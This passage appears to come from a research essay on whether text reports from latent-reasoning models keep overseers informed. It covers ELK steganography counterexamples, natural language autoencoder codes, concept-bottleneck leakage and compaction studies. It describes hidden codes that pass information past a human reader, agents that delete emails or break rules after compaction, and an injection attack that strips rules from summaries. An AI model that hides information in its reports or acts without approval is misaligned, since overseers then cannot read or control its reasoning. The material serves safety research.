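Even a report that contains everything the later steps need can leave an overseer uninformed. The later steps may get a fact from the choice of one phrasing over another, or from a false statement that the model has learned to interpret. Either would break premise 3, that the report carries its information in the ordinary meaning of its words. Carrying information in some other way is usually called *steganography*. Training can produce such texts without anyone intending it, such as one that uses the code word "zebra" for 30, even though the term suggests a deliberate secret.

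### Useful to another AI

The idea of rewarding a report for being useful to another computation predates most latent reasoning models. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest the group held in early 2022 on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In the standard example, an AI predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show, but a thief may have hacked the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. A *reporter* reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is meant to translate what the AI knows. Training might instead produce one that gives whatever answer a person watching the camera would believe, since both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people can see what happened.

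One family of entries proposed rewarding the reporter according to how well a second AI could use its answers to guess the first AI's internal state, predict future observations or carry out some task. A reporter that only repeats what a person would believe leaves out the hacked camera, so its answers should help less. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed a "knowledge bottleneck", in which the model has to rely on the reporter's output to make its own predictions. The entry closest to the design examined here is probably *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, where the reporter has to be useful to the AI it reports on. While that AI plans, it must periodically turn its internal state into something people can understand, then continue from that.

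The Alignment Research Center answered these entries with a counterexample. A reporter can vary the phrasing and syntax of an answer without changing its meaning, and the second AI can learn what the variations stand for. Very little freedom in wording is enough. If a vague report on the puzzle with four letters in four boxes could be worded in 24 equally natural ways, the choice of wording could in principle identify the arrangement.

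When people can't answer a question, the reporter can also pass information by choosing its answer without regard to the truth. Such answers can carry more information than true ones. If the true answer to a question is "yes" 99% of the time, a true answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, while a freely chosen one can carry a full bit. A reward for usefulness alone would then favour the freely chosen answers.

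Entrants proposed limiting what an answer conveys beyond its meaning, either by stripping out the wording or by asking only questions with few possible answers. They also proposed requiring the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter can't make up each one separately.

The reply was a harder counterexample, in which the reporter could describe a consistent but invented world and encode information in the details that no observation settles. An extreme example of such a detail is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A designer can avoid questions that are so plainly irrelevant, but when tampering is possible, observations also leave many relevant details unsettled, including whether anyone tampered at all. Rewording the answers doesn't help here, because the information is encoded in what the sentences claim, which rewording preserves.

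The Alignment Research Center considered the code in the phrasing to be essentially always available, and gave only an honourable mention to entries that this code defeated. It was less sure that the invented world was always available, because a consistent description that also carries the right information may be too hard to compute. Entries that could be defeated only by the invented world therefore won prizes.

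*ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* suggests a response to the harder case. AIs trained from different starting points would probably use the free details differently, so trainers could pass one AI's notes to another and let it continue. The second AI could still use the ordinary meaning, but the first AI's private additions would look like nonsense to it. The author expects the AIs' conventions to converge eventually, so swapping notes would reduce the hidden information without eliminating it. The author also proposes giving the AI a few "free bits" outside language for whatever it can't put into words, so that researchers would at least know where to look for the unreadable part.

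### Natural language autoencoders

These arguments were about hypothetical systems. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar reward on large models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild it from the description. They rewarded the first model according to how well the second rebuilt the hidden state, as in the ELK entries where a second AI guesses the internal state.

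A natural language autoencoder (NLA) involves three copies of a language model, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains:

1. The *target* is the model under study. It stays frozen, and the researchers record its hidden state h at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up, while it processes a text.
2. The *verbaliser* receives h in place of a word's vector and writes a description z, which consists of four or five short passages.
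3. The *reconstructor* reads z and produces an estimate of h. It contains only the target's layers up to the one where the researchers recorded h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

loss = E[ ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖² ]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, like the writer in Markovian training, and its reward increases as the distance decreases.

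The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor reads the description. The target never sees it, and would continue in exactly the same way if the verbaliser wrote nonsense. NLAs therefore don't test premises 1 and 2 for the target, but they are good evidence on premise 3, because the reconstructor has only the text to work from and training rewards only successful reconstruction.

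Nothing in the loss requires readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on a KL penalty and a *warm start* for it. For the warm start, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 about half a page of instructions and then a snippet of text, and had it describe what a language model reading the snippet must be "thinking about". They trained the verbaliser to write these descriptions from the corresponding hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

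The descriptions can be useful to people. In one test, an automated auditor investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description changes the target's behavior. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its hidden state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the target's own state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a stricter test, they replaced the whole state with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently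 produced "mouse" in the older Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The target kept its hidden states at all other positions, so the text was far from its only input.

### What the reconstructor uses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for steganography by changing the descriptions and measuring how far the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Shortening each description to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, caused large drops that may have grown during training. But both of these changes remove information, so the large drops are not clear evidence of steganography.

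Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did a similar test on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, with a wider range of changes:

| Change to the description | Share of the reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

Replacing words with synonyms should break a code that depends on exact wording. Most of the score remained after the replacement, so the reconstructor mainly uses what the content words mean. This is good evidence against the simpler of the two counterexamples from 2022, at least for these models and this much training.

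It isn't evidence against the harder one, because paraphrasing preserves false claims along with true ones. NLA descriptions contain many false claims. In the researchers' example, the description of a text about Korean historical records says the text mentions a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", but it doesn't. When the researchers deleted single claims, deleting a true one hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy.

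*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this is to be expected when training rewards identifying a state rather than describing it. The wrong Korean source helps because it still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The paper also points out that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, though it should have fallen if training put real pressure on them. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was thinking.

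It is unclear how much the reconstruction depends on the false details. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B and found that about 90% of its names, numbers and quotations had no support in the text. Swapping these details for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. Dingeto instead changed one specific claim at a time in 1,517 cases and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on it in only about 2% of them, which Dingeto warns is a lower bound. The two studies used different models and different kinds of edits. Changing every name at once may also change the overall theme, as when "Bing Maps" becomes "Stripe Payment", whereas the rest of the description can make up for a single change.

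The clearest case of a code comes from Dingeto's experiments with tiny models trained on invented stories. Each story fills in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so every claim about it can be checked. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser described the hidden state as a story about Mia "at the market carrying a mirror", who goes on to paint. The reconstruction score was 0.94 out of 1. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14, but changing "Mia", the only correct word of the four, lowered it by 0.01. Dingeto recorded the hidden state before the activity appears in the story, so the state couldn't have contained it. In effect, the verbaliser and reconstructor passed information through a detail the verbaliser was free to invent, much as the 2022 counterexample predicted.

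This happened in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto then gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output. The share of false coded words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words kept their influence. The false words had therefore acquired a meaning that only the verbaliser and the reconstructor trained with it shared.

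The stories use small fixed vocabularies, and a verbaliser for a large model can describe things accurately in many more ways. But the result shows that such codes can arise from the ordinary training recipe, with no reward for secrecy. The sentences were also good English, whereas in some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. They think enough further training would probably produce steganography even with the warm start, though they haven't seen this happen.

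### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start does much to keep the text readable. A robustness study from the summer of 2026 tested whether it also determines what the text claims, by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changing only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the verbaliser's descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words that are the same for every hidden state take up space without helping the reconstructor.

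A third version started from descriptions that Claude had tried to make entirely false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers compared this NLA with one that started from normal descriptions. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, since nobody knows what would be true of the model's computation.

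| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but it hardly changed the false descriptions and made the normal ones less accurate. So training for usefulness quickly removed irrelevant content but did little to remove false content that varied with the hidden state.

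The researchers offer two explanations. A few true elements in the descriptions may be enough for a decent reconstruction. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about this word matters far more than the others. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern, so that the reconstructor can learn which kinds of texts lead to which kinds of mistakes.

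These explanations have different consequences for premise 3. If the reconstructor uses the correctly quoted word and ignores the rest, any reader can see the useful information, and the errors around it are harmless. If it has learned to interpret the errors, the premise fails. The result with the last paragraph favours the harmless explanation, but the study doesn't decide between them. Giving the false descriptions to the reconstructor from the normal run could do so, because the quoted word should help any reconstructor, while a regular pattern of errors should help only one that had learned it.

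The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the training documents in Anthropic's standard setup. Another language model judged the claims. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of both small NLAs, so a higher FVE does not guarantee a more accurate text, at least when comparing different models.

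Reconstruction can also be a poor guide to how informative the descriptions are within one training run. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed twelve runs on Qwen3-8B and tested how much the descriptions would tell an auditor. All the scores improved during the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising, but the descriptions revealed less about which mathematical technique the model had used and which period a book came from, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the descriptions lost this information because other information was more useful for reconstruction. The early improvement is still encouraging, because for most ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the period of a book, the age of a blogger or an essay writer's native language from the NLA's descriptions than from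 the original text.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The KL penalty does little against false statements in ordinary English, and the codes in Dingeto's stories consist of such statements. The stories have twelve possible places. If the reference model gave all twelve equal probability, naming any one of them with certainty would add log 12, or about 2.5, to the KL term, whether or not it was the right place. The penalty favours the truth over a code if the reference model usually reports the right place. If the reference model usually gets the place wrong, keeping the verbaliser close to it would help to preserve the falsehoods. For the reports of a latent reasoner, the reference model would already have to be good at describing hidden reasoning, which is the ability that the training is supposed to produce.

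A length limit removes padding, as the Carthage experiments show. It also prevents an NLA from copying its input, because Anthropic's descriptions are under 500 tokens and the texts are longer. But a limit creates pressure to put more information into each remaining word, and the reconstructor can use that information even if it isn't part of the word's ordinary meaning. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* suggests this is why names and numbers matter so much, since a single name can narrow down the possibilities more than a general description of the topic.

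Paraphrasing can be part of the system as well as a test. If another model rewords every report before the reader receives it, a code in the wording stops working and training no longer rewards it. But a code in the details would survive, because the paraphrasing model would turn "Mia is at the market" into something like "Mia has gone to the market". A freer rewrite that corrected or removed suspicious details would destroy more codes, but the paraphrasing model would need a way to identify the false ones. The rewrite could also lose facts that the reader needs, as the two-sentence summaries of NLA descriptions did.

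**A different reader** is the best check discussed here for a code in false details. In the Markovian experiments, it was hard to tell whether Llama's chains of thought contained a code or GPT-2 was just a weak reader. Dingeto's comparison avoids this problem by looking at individual claims. A weak reader should get less from all of them, but a reader that only lacks the code should get less only from the false ones. The comparison requires knowing which claims are true, and it reveals little about a code that both readers know. They could share a code if they learned from similar data or if their conventions converge, as predicted in the ELK entry.

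A different reader can also provide the reward during training. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turn a hidden state back into an approximation of the original text, then have a separate, frozen model answer questions from it. Their rewards cover the general meaning and the exact words. Compared with the strongest earlier method, this recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details. The frozen model can't learn a new code, but the writer can still learn which wordings get the desired answers from it. A weaker reader is less likely to pick up a complicated code, but it may miss plain statements that a person would understand. Training would then favour simple reports over complete ones.

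None of these measures rewards truth directly, so *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a reward that does. A program searches the original text for each name and number in the description and rewards the verbaliser for those it finds. Over 800 steps, the share of names and numbers found in the text rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. The false details were apparently unnecessary, since the reconstructor did just as well with true ones. Exact matching is a crude test, though, because a name can appear in the text and still be part of a false claim in the description.

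Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model as the judge. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because vague claims are hard to prove false. They therefore applied it only for the final 50 steps, which made the claims considerably more accurate without much loss elsewhere. Both methods can check only what the description says about the input text. In a report on hidden reasoning, an equivalent method could check "The crosswords took 30 minutes" but not "I multiplied 10 by 3".

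Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbaliser. Small additional networks are trained with that model to predict chosen facts from its hidden state, which keeps these facts easy to read. In the invented stories, newly trained verbalisers then reported the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, 44% of the words the verbaliser named were in the text, compared with 6% without this training. Some false words still affected the reconstruction, so the method only reduced the problem in this model. It also covers only facts chosen in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the additional networks.

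### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

Researchers found the same problem earlier in a simpler kind of model. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates concepts that people have named, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird in an image, and then predicts the image's class, such as the bird's species, from those estimates alone. People should be able to understand the prediction by reading the estimates, and to change it by correcting them.

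In practice, the concept values often carry more than the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of this *leakage* by the condition

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the model's value for a concept, C is the concept's true value and Y is the label. If the model's "wing colour" reveals more about the species than the real wing colour does, something else is passing through it. This usually happens because the model passes on a number such as 0.83 instead of a plain yes or no, and the second stage can learn to use the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses "hard" versions that pass on only yes or no.

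These models are trained on images that people have labelled with the right concepts, an advantage that self-reports lack. Leakage still occurs, because rewarding correct concepts doesn't prevent their values from carrying extra information. Written reports consist of separate words, so they can't leak information through decimals. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens leaves much more room for extra information than a short list of yes-or-no answers.

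The tests for leakage also apply quite well here. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures accuracy after shuffling the concepts, when a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. It also replaces the model's own concept estimates with the true values, which should never lower accuracy if the second stage uses the concepts' meaning. The paper's own model passed both tests, while another type that reads continuous values leaked strongly.

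A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one, ECBM (0.0017, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others). This was because ECBM predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. Similarly, a report would show no sign of a code if the later steps didn't use the report, so tests of premise 3 mean little until premises 1 and 2 hold.

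Replacing the model's values with true ones suggests a test for latent reasoners that doesn't require finding or deciphering a code. On tasks with known intermediate results, experimenters could replace the model's reports with plain, correct ones written by people. A reader that relies on ordinary meaning should do at least as well with these, apart from some difficulty with the unfamiliar style. Yan and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced a trained model's summaries with another model's, and accuracy fell only slightly.

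*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how leakage can make such a model's predictions worse when people correct its concepts, because a correction puts in the concept's true value and removes whatever else the second stage was using. Correcting a report could have the same effect. Suppose Carmen's crosswords took 30 minutes, but the writer and reader had come to use "45 minutes" to mean 30. The reader would get the right total of 70 from the original report, but could get it wrong after an overseer corrected the figure to 30.

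## What passing only text forward costs

Even a report in plain, accurate words can be a poor substitute for the hidden state that the program deletes. The hidden state may hold more information than fits in the report, and the model may use the available space poorly. Writing reports also takes time. If these drawbacks are large, developers have a reason to keep the hidden state, and then an overseer gets no reports that the model's later computation depends on.

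### How much a report can hold

A token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 500-token report carries at most about 8,300 bits. One hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, nominally holds 65,536 bits, and a model that keeps its latent vectors or its KV cache passes on many such vectors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives this gap as its first reason to expect a move to hidden reasoning. The essay says it would be strange if tokens for human speech sounds were the best language for a machine that computes with vectors.

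The figure of 65,536 bits greatly overstates what a later step could use. Small changes to the numbers in a vector usually make no difference to what the model does next, so the last few bits of each number carry no useful information. The numbers also depend on one another, and many different vectors lead to the same continuation. When Liang and Pan's small model did arithmetic modulo 50, it had to carry forward one of 50 values, which takes less than 6 bits, whatever the size of its vectors. The essay accepts that tokens might divide the space of vectors into the categories that matter, so that sampling a token discards only information the model doesn't need. Tokens may even be more reliable than vectors over many steps, because small errors can build up in a vector, while writing a token rounds them off.

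Text also carries less than its maximum of 16.6 bits per token, which it would reach only if every entry in the vocabulary were equally likely. Such text would be gibberish. In ordinary prose, the earlier words make the next one fairly predictable. If a good language model typically gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, each token carries 3 bits and a 500-token report carries 1,500. A KL penalty pushes reports towards this lower rate. At that rate, a readable report uses less than a fifth of its nominal capacity, so premise 3, that the words carry the information in their ordinary meaning, limits how much a report can pass forward.

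### Remembering an arbitrary subset

Suppose the writer has checked 10,000 files, and the reader may later have to say whether any given file was faulty. If each file is as likely to be faulty as not, there are 2^10,000 possible sets of results. The writer needs a different report for each set, which takes 10,000 bits. That is at least 603 tokens if each token carries as much information as it can, and about 3,300 at 3 bits per token. A plain list of the roughly 5,000 faulty files would be even longer.

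The amount of text needed falls quickly when the facts have some pattern. If exactly 100 of the files are faulty, about 800 bits, or some 270 tokens of prose, are enough to identify them. If the faulty files are the ones a particular programmer edited last Tuesday, one sentence is enough.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) generalises this by treating compaction as a game. Alice sees the whole history and sends Bob one message, and Bob must then answer a question that Alice didn't know when she wrote it. The shortest summary that keeps the error below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that would do the same for Alice and Bob. Computer scientists have already worked out that length for many kinds of question. For example, suppose an agent records which outside software packages a program uses, and a user may later ask whether any of them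 is on a list of packages with known security holes. If the list can name any package, the summary has to identify every package the program uses, so it can't be much shorter than the original record.

These limits on information hold however clever the reader is, but a language model may not be able to write the shortest possible summary or use it. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context, about 500,000 tokens, and told the model that after compaction it would only have to say whether a given address had been on the list. The model wrote summaries of around 1,800 characters, in which it described the list in general terms (fake PayPal pages, family history sites, a lot about Montreal) and acknowledged that it would have to guess. In three runs it was wrong on 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions,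 no better than chance, compared with 2% when it had the full list in context.

A Bloom filter, a compact string of bits that records a set but gives some false alarms, would have been wrong on only about a third of the questions at the same size. But it looks like random noise, so an overseer who wanted readable reports would have to forbid such encodings. It is also unclear whether a language model could decode such a string from its context.

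### What short notes can still do

A long series of reports can carry out a large computation even if each report holds little information. Suppose a lock has 40 on-off switches and opens at only one setting. Trying every setting may take about a trillion attempts, but between attempts the model only has to remember the 40 bits of the latest setting.

In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. In their system, a model marks the beginning of a sub-problem, works on it, and writes an answer. The program then deletes the working, keeps the answer, and recomputes the answer's KV cache, so that no hidden state from the deleted part remains. They prove that for any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, there is one transformer of fixed size that produces the same outputs. When the machine needs T steps and S cells of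 tape, the transformer generates a number of tokens proportional to T, and its context never grows beyond a length proportional to S.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The notes must contain everything the rest of the computation depends on. If two histories lead to the same notes, they must also lead to the same continuation.
- The notes may be as long as the computation's working memory. This includes the question, if the program has erased it.
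- The model condenses its text when the text has grown to more than twice the length of the notes. Condensing after every token would also keep the context short, but it would multiply the time by a factor proportional to S.
- The transformer has a particular design, including an idealised form of attention that averages over only the best-matching positions.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. With notes of polynomial length, such a model can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial memory, however long it takes. An ordinary chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems that take polynomial time, which most theorists believe is a smaller class.

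Yang and colleagues trained a tiny model of 25 million parameters to solve Einstein's puzzle, which involves working out who lives in which of five houses, and to delete parts of its text as it worked. With a context of 2,048 tokens, it solved 97% of the puzzles, compared with 25% for a model that never deleted anything and ran out of space. Deletion reduced the longest text from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. The model learned what to delete from examples that a program had solved and marked, so it didn't have to discover for itself what was worth keeping.

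In principle, a model loses no capability under a strict text bottleneck if it has enough time and its notes are complete. An overseer can't rely on short reports to keep a model from carrying out a long plan, but the bottleneck does ensure that the state of the plan appears in the text at every cut.

### Instructions lost in compaction

Summaries often omit rules such as "never email anyone outside the company", even though such a rule fits into a dozen tokens, which almost any report has room for.

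Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so having a rule in context does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

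Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on requests that would break a rule stated earlier in the session. No model broke the rule while it could see the full history. After compaction replaced the history with a summary, the models broke the rule 30% of the time. The rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it left the rule out. The rate depended mainly on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

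Chen then edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed from the summary and 0% of the time when it was put back. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a model's later behavior can depend on the ordinary meaning of a sentence in a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern: models violated the rules in 87% of runs after a summary that omitted them and in none after a summary that kept them.

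Losing a rule does harm only if something then prompts the agent to break it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found no unsafe action in 90 trials and concluded that a missing rule does not by itself establish unsafe behaviour. Chen's sessions, by contrast, each ended with a request the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Models also have some rules in their weights. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models mostly follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

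How often summaries lose rules is much less certain. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly compressed the instruction files of 20 coding agents by half, using Claude Code's compaction command and Sonnet 4.6. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found far smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions.

| Study | Material | Rules kept |
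|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Agents' instruction files, one round | 53% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | The same files, five rounds | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Long histories with an added instruction | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding sessions with rules from the original task, best method | 28.6% |
| *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* | Real coding sessions, 269 user constraints | 81% |

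The lower figures partly reflect how the researchers ran the tests. Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any summary that exceeded its length limit before they scored it, so a rule near the end of a long summary counted as lost. In one of their three settings, Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate chats into one history and put the instruction in the first chat. A summariser could reasonably treat such an instruction as out of date. The 81% comes from ordinary use and is probably the best guide to what a programmer would see, although it covers only the next summary, not a series.

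At both ends of the table, summaries tended to lose rules about how to work. In the real sessions, they kept 93.8% of the requirements about what to build but dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work. Wang and colleagues also found that summaries were least likely to keep rules about process. The general rule from the discussion of misleading reports predicts this, because an agent can continue without knowing that it should ask first, but not without knowing which feature it is building.

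Most of these losses therefore come from poor choices about what to keep rather than from a lack of space, although space does matter. As Chen cut the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Training could improve these choices, as it did for Cao and Xie's summaries. But if the reward were for finishing the task, the writer would learn to keep a rule only if breaking it lowered the reward, so someone would have to check for violations during training.

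Decisions are at risk as well as rules. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a coding session in which compaction lost a decision and the agent then behaved differently. The paper points out that after each compaction, an agent has to work out again what it intended and which claims in its notes it had established. A summary that turns "this probably works" into "this works" removes the distinction between what the agent had established and what it only thought likely.

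The bottleneck is also a convenient target for an attacker. Chen planted text in the material that an agent read, to try to make the summary leave out a rule. An optimised version of this attack raised violations from 0% to 65% in a model that had resisted a simpler version.

### Keeping rules outside the report

The obvious remedy is to copy the rules instead of summarising them. Chen's version, which adds about 47 tokens after each compaction, brought violations back to 0%. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any standing instructions, and append the list to every summary. This method retained more than 90% of the instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted each line by type and kept the rules word for word, which preserved 96% of them over five rounds.

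That last figure is almost guaranteed, because the same kind of classifier determines both what counts as a rule and what to keep. Recognising a rule is the hard part. When Zerhoudi and colleagues phrased rules as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", a one-step classifier recognised 62% of them, while a method that checks whether removing the line could make some action unsafe recognised 90%. About half of the safety sentences in a sample of American drug labels are plain statements of this kind.

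Some deployed tools already do something similar. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Mistral's agent restores the user's earlier messages after compaction, and the Hermes agent protects the first three messages of a session. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that keeps user instructions and the model's own text unaltered for two compaction cycles, then drops them. This avoids the gradual drift of a repeatedly rewritten summary, but it loses the older information entirely.

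Whether such additions weaken the design depends on who can write to them. A user's instruction existed before the hidden reasoning and doesn't depend on it. If the program copies the instruction directly from the user's message, it is part of what the reader is meant to see, so premise 1 still holds. The overseer can read the instruction too. The list that Wang and colleagues use comes close to this, because the agent's own text never goes into it.

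A method that sorts everything in the context is riskier. If notes that look like rules are more likely to survive, a model could learn to write "Never modify the second file", and the program would carry that sentence forward for the rest of the session. The sentence is readable, but the list now counts as part of the report because the model can write to it.

A list of rules also can't replace the report's account of how the rules apply. If the user, halfway through a session, approves deleting newsletters, the next segment needs both that approval and the original instruction. The list also has to leave out rules the user has withdrawn.

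### Time, training and the length of a segment

Reading a report is quick, because a transformer processes all its tokens at once. Writing one is slow, because each token needs its own pass through the layers, just as each latent step does. If a report has m tokens and a segment has k latent steps, writing reports takes up m / (k + m) of the steps. For a report of 100 tokens:

| Latent steps between reports | Share of steps spent writing reports |
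|---|---|
| 6 | 94% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

Today's latent reasoners gain little beyond about six steps, so with reports of this length they would spend nearly all their time writing. That would defeat their purpose, since speed is their main advantage over a written chain of thought. Very short reports, such as the equations in Thinking States, keep the overhead low, though that system still did much worse than a chain of thought on school mathematics. The condensing rule in *PENCIL* corresponds roughly to the second row. It keeps the overhead to a constant factor, but even a factor of two is large for a model that serves millions of users.

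Writing long summaries of long histories also takes time and money. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13, and that the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. This is why agents summarise their latest summary rather than the full record each time, even though errors then accumulate. In the tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 took 74 seconds on average to compress one agent's instructions when the target was half the length, and seven minutes when it was a tenth. However, a shorter context makes each later token cheaper and, as the experiments with summaries showed, often improves the reasoning.

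Frequent reports have a less obvious drawback, because each cut can lose something. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of instructions when they condensed 10,000 tokens of an agent's history, while at 100,000 tokens one of the better methods kept 36%. Compacting a 100,000-token session every 10,000 tokens would take about ten compactions. If each kept 90% of the instructions independently, 35% would be left at the end, almost the same as with one late compaction. The true figure may be higher, because a rule that has survived once is already part of a short text. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so they leave this trade-off open.

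Much of the slowdown in training comes from the latent reasoning, not the reports. Ordinary pretraining is efficient because a transformer can process every token of a text in parallel. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explains that this becomes impossible when each step needs the hidden result of the one before. Deeper passes also take longer, so fewer of them fit into a training run, which rarely lasts more than six months. A text bottleneck could help by cutting a long chain of hidden steps into short segments. If the trainers already have good reports for every cut, they can train all the segments in parallel, as Amos and colleagues did with annotated thoughts. With reinforcement learning they can't, because the second segment can't start until the model has written the first report.

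How much a strict bottleneck reduces accuracy is still largely unmeasured. Hiding the question in Markovian training lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and some of that may have been chance. But those models reasoned in text. Nobody seems to have published the comparison developers would care about, between two copies of the same latent reasoner, one that keeps its hidden memory and one that has only its reports.

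### Whether developers would accept the cost

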